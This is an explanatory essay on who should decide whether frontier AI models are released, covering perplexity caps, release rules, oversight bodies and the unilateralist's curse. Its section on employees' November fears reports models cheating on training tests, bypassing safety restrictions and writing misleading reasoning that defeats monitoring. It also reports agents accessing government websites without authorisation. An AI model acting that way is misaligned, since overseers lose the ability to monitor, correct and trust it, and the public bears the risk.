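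Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and better models have lower perplexity. The tester shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability it gave to each actual next token. If these probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e*^loss, where *e* is about 2.718. If a model gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity over the two is 4, so it was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens.

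Pachocki argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that later methods mainly make use of it. Companies could therefore agree on a series of limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Each company would promise not to train past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

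Unlike rules about release, such a limit would apply to models that a company never releases. It would also be harder to argue about than a word like "significantly". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought it a good candidate for one measure among several.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had serious drawbacks as a limit. In his view, loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes them capable. It is also easy to game. And a limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which would make their models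 more capable without bringing them any closer to the limit.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much the measure misses. It compares open-weight models that predicted text equally well but came out at different times. Scores on a general index of ability rose 52% as fast among these models as among the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the best models' scores rose by 10 points in a year, scores at a fixed perplexity would still rise by about 5. Ivanov concluded that a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, but was unsure whether this held for the leading companies' closed models. Those companies might also improve their models faster in other ways once a cap gave them a reason to.

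Companies could game a limit because it rewards them for scoring badly. For instance, a company could train its model without some of the kinds of writing that the test uses. The model would predict that writing worse and stay within the limit, but still be just as good at finding flaws in software. An agreed test and outside inspectors would make this harder.

Perplexity also can't show whether a particular release is too dangerous. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so they have the same perplexity, yet Anthropic judged one safe for the public and restricted the other. Pachocki and Kaplan, though, were discussing how fast companies should build more capable models. For that purpose, a rough measure may be much better than none, especially if companies combine it with tests of what fully trained models can do.

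### Choosing the line

The best argument for rules is that they change when and how people judge. OpenAI chose its Critical threshold before it had a model that crossed it, so wanting to sell Astra could not have influenced the choice. If Anthropic had not published its rule, outsiders could not have accused it of publishing late. A company also has to explain why it treats two similar models differently if the same threshold applies to both.

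These advantages shrink if a company changes its rules whenever they become inconvenient. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Many of the changes fixed real faults, and the company publishes each version with a list of changes, so readers can see what it has given up. A law is harder to change, but legislators also retreat from hard limits, as they did in New York.

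People still have to judge where to set a rule's limit. Suppose that Ruth and Ben, who disagreed about how bad a cyberattack would be, have to write one rule for all future models with the same benefits. Ruth wants to withhold any model that adds more than a 1% chance of an attack, and Ben would allow up to 3.3%. They might settle on 2%. They could then compare each model's forecast with the limit instead of arguing about each model. But Ruth would still think that a model with a 1.5% risk should be withheld, and Ben would still think that one with a 3% risk should be released.

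## Who should make the decision?

Ruth and Ben could settle on a 2% limit between themselves, but a major cyberattack would also hurt hospital patients, small businesses and people in other countries, none of whom had a say in that limit. If the decision to release a model depends partly on values, it matters whose values they are. At the moment they are mostly the values of the company that built the model. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, judged Anthropic's choices about Claude Mythos Preview reasonable, but pointed out that the next company's might not be. It argued that democracies shouldn't have to depend on "the moral restraint of corporate leaders".

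### What employees feared in November 2026

People inside the companies also disagree about how much danger is too much. In her 24 November article, Mills cited more than two dozen sources on why many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' strongest unreleased models were unsafe to release. The sources said recent advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had made these models difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

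The sources gave two main reasons. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating on them, sometimes by bypassing safety restrictions. The most advanced models also write down less of their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it, so people can't rely on it to monitor them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

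Some employees thought this was a technical problem that researchers could fix. Others wanted the companies to keep their best models for internal use, perhaps while selling scientific or business products that drew on them. A third group wanted to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and researchers feared the executives would put profits first.

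An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, since keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

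Anthropic's reply is a good objection to the employees' proposal to keep the best models inside the companies. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* describes how a model that only staff can use might help build a more capable successor. If something goes wrong at that stage, a check just before public release may come too late.

Politicians reacted within a day. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quotes four senators. Mark Kelly wanted safeguards and "independent examiners" inside the companies, Brian Schatz and Chris Van Hollen said Congress could not wait, and Bernie Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI development. By the end of the month, OpenAI's leaders had proposed limits on superintelligence and Anthropic had announced a six-week delay to its next model. Both companies had been talking about slowing down since September, so it would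 be a mistake to credit the article with either move.

Outsiders can't check the central claim, since nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's permission. They also can't tell how common the fear is. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but "many employees" could mean 5% of the staff or half of them. It would take an anonymous survey to find out.

The companies' public statements, which outsiders can check, fit the story. Axios reported that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that it would do things nobody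 had authorised. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without permission. This makes the employees' worries more credible, but it doesn't show that the models they had in mind in November were too dangerous to release.

### Executives and their staff

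A company's executives know more about an unreleased model than outsiders do, and they can act quickly. Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview is the best example in their favour, because the company dealt with a danger when no rule required it to.

AI companies also have the most to gain from a release. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that companies have "extremely strong commercial incentives to launch fast". Connor Leahy, who decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2 and is now US executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, told Axios that regulation should never come from industry, just as a referee should never play for one of the teams. The AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted in *5 Takes on Mythos*, complained that without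 government oversight "we are entirely at the mercy of individual CEOs".

AI companies say much the same. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* states that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules. This is welcome, but a company that says this can still lobby over every detail of the rules.

Employees know many of the same facts as executives and often understand the models better. The September delay shows that they can change a decision. But nobody elected them either, and their views are unlikely to be representative, since people who think nobody should build such models rarely apply to work there. Their knowledge is a better reason to consult them than to let them decide.

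*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that a company could set up a board that reviews releases, gives whistleblowers someone to trust, and might have the power to delay or veto a release. It also describes how earlier boards failed. Google closed one a week after announcing it, following protests about some of its members. Nine of the eleven members of a board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting them. A board is therefore a weak check if the company can ignore or abolish it. *Radical Optionality* recommends that employees be able to report risks to government offices without fear of retaliation, which would help even if the company's own board did nothing.

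### Five companies and one mistake

Better executives would not solve the whole problem. Suppose that five companies have similar models, and that releasing any of them would do more harm than good. All five care only about what is best for the world, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one company releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

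*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when any member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. If each of *N* members has an independent chance *p* of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The members' estimates of the step's value may be right on average, but the most optimistic member decides, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high.

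One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who introduced a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. GPT-2 spread similarly, though without the damage, because two students were enough to make a copy public.

*p* depends on how bad the release would be. Bostrom and colleagues assume that each member's estimate equals the true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value of a release is −1, each company has a 16% chance of thinking it beneficial, and at least one of five will go ahead 58% of the time. If the true value is −3, those figures fall to 0.13% and 0.7%. The curse is therefore worst when a release would be only slightly harmful, unless companies' errors are as large as the harm they are trying to estimate.

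The same arithmetic applies when any one member can block something good. In Norse myth, the god Baldr could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused, so he had to stay. The table compares three ways for five people to decide, assuming each person is wrong 10% of the time.

| Rule | Chance of releasing a harmful model | Chance of blocking a beneficial one |
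|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one can block | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority voting looks excellent here only because the errors in this example are independent. If all five companies rely on the same flawed test, they will all be wrong together, and every figure in the table becomes 10%. AI companies recruit from the same small field and read the same research, so their errors are probably partly correlated. That correlation lowers the 41% figure, which makes the curse weaker, but it also makes a vote among companies less useful.

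Real companies also care about money. If commercial pressure raises each company's chance of a wrong release from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one releases the model rises to 67%.

A company can partly correct for the curse by itself. Before releasing a model, it can ask why rivals with similar models have held back, and require stronger evidence of safety if it seems to be the only optimist. Sensible bidders at auctions similarly bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is often whoever overestimated it most. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that whether a group suffers from the curse depends on what its members are like. Companies can also talk to one another, as Leahy did with other researchers about GPT-2. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources,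 until they could discuss the safety of the work. They resumed after agreeing on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

Some people think unilateral action does more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret, so a vote among those people would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that a wider vote, including the public, might have supported Ellsberg. His case is a good argument for letting employees warn the public about a model, but a much weaker one for letting a single company publish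 the model's weights.

The curse concerns mistakes, but differences in values can have the same effect. If five companies agree on every forecast but set different limits on acceptable risk, the company with the highest limit will release first, although nobody has made an error. A vote among the five would reflect only the values of AI companies. Bostrom and colleagues note that such a vote leaves out the people who would be affected. It also leaves out those who could have joined the group but never developed the ability because they thought it was a bad idea, which in AI would include anyone who refused to build such models because of the danger.

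### Reviewers, governments and international bodies

Outside reviewers have less to gain from a release than executives do. Gupta, Lanteigne and Heath (2020) proposed in *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* that panels of independent experts help to decide which AI research is safe to publish. In November 2026 OpenAI went further and let four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and what the assessors may publish. But OpenAI invited the assessors and can stop inviting them. Their expertise also gives them no special right to decide how much risk other people should bear, so they are better placed to check the forecast than to make that decision.

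Elected governments have a better claim to set it, because the people at risk can vote them out. In June, shortly before the order that shut down Claude Fable 5, Amodei argued for compulsory tests and audits. He also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release when outside assessors found unacceptable risks.

*Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026) accepts that concerns about models like Mythos are legitimate but opposes requiring government approval before release. Events in 2026 give critics of pre-approval some support. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research organisation FAR.AI, called the process "very ad hoc". Later in June, the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with each customer approved individually (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Axios'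 *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes companies negotiating with many agencies that sometimes disagreed with one another. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, whose author stresses that he isn't speaking for OpenAI, argues that an executive order created a testing programme that was supposedly voluntary but in practice made companies seek permission.

These are mainly complaints about how the government decided. A clear law, with published criteria and a right of appeal, would address many of them, but it would not give officials the skills to judge a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a required review is only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It also notes that there are only about five leading developers, so the government might be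 able to assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

Toner would give neither side full control. She wants a technically capable agency that works closely with the companies, along with outside audits and legal liability. She also thinks the main check should be a regular assessment of each company's most capable models, perhaps every quarter, rather than a review at release, when everyone is under pressure to finish quickly and the model may already have done harm. OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says developers should have to document safety before continuing certain kinds of training.

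Sharing the decision can block more beneficial models. Suppose a company and an agency must both approve a release, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will release only 1% of harmful models but block 19% of beneficial ones. That trade-off is good for open weights, since the two can reconsider a wrongly blocked model a few months later, but it is less attractive for a hosted model. The agency has a strong reason to run its own tests, because if it relies on the company's, the two will often make the same mistakes, and the share of harmful models released will rise from 1% towards 10%.

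National governments can't remove the unilateralist's curse, because a model released in one country can cause damage in others. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it. An international body could represent more of the people at risk. UN Today complained that Anthropic had no government mandate or international oversight when it chose who could use Mythos Preview. But if an international body needs everyone's agreement, one member can block a decision the others support, as vetoes in the UN Security Council show. Governments may also vote in their own interests, which the simple model of the curse leaves out.

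### Who gets the withheld model?

Restricting a model gives power to whoever still has it. Fortune (2026) wrote that the limited release of Mythos Preview put unusual power in one company's hands. *5 Takes on Mythos* applies the objection to countries, because governments that can't build such models, including those in Europe, may lose access to tools that matter for their security. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency warned about the effects on European security and sovereignty.

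The problem would grow if companies stopped releasing their best models, a possibility that Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* raised in response to the Mythos decision. Withholding models to keep them from criminals could then leave them with someone more dangerous. In the worst case, AI Futures Notes warns, a single person or small group could use a powerful internal model to take control.

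One answer is to restrict the model but widen the list of those who can use it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments and AI companies to give defenders advanced AI before the ability to attack becomes widespread, and to deal with old problems such as underfunded maintenance. This would help defenders who had to do without Mythos Preview, such as Daniel Stenberg, but not a country that the United States didn't trust. *5 Takes on Mythos* recommends that such countries negotiate for access now, using whatever leverage they have.

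Publishing the weights of the best models would go much further. It would end companies' control over access, but it would also give attackers permanent access to the models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* criticises what it sees as an unspoken agreement among companies to publish only models weaker than their best. OpenAI approved its open model GPT-OSS partly because stronger closed models already existed. Meta, long a champion of open models, cited new safety concerns when it suggested keeping its most capable ones private.

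Competition is another safeguard. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's November proposal that it gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But each new company with a dangerous model might wrongly release it. If each company has the same 10% chance of error, going from five companies to ten raises the chance of at least one wrongful release from 41% to 65%. Shared limits would reduce that risk without reducing the number of companies, if all ten kept to them.
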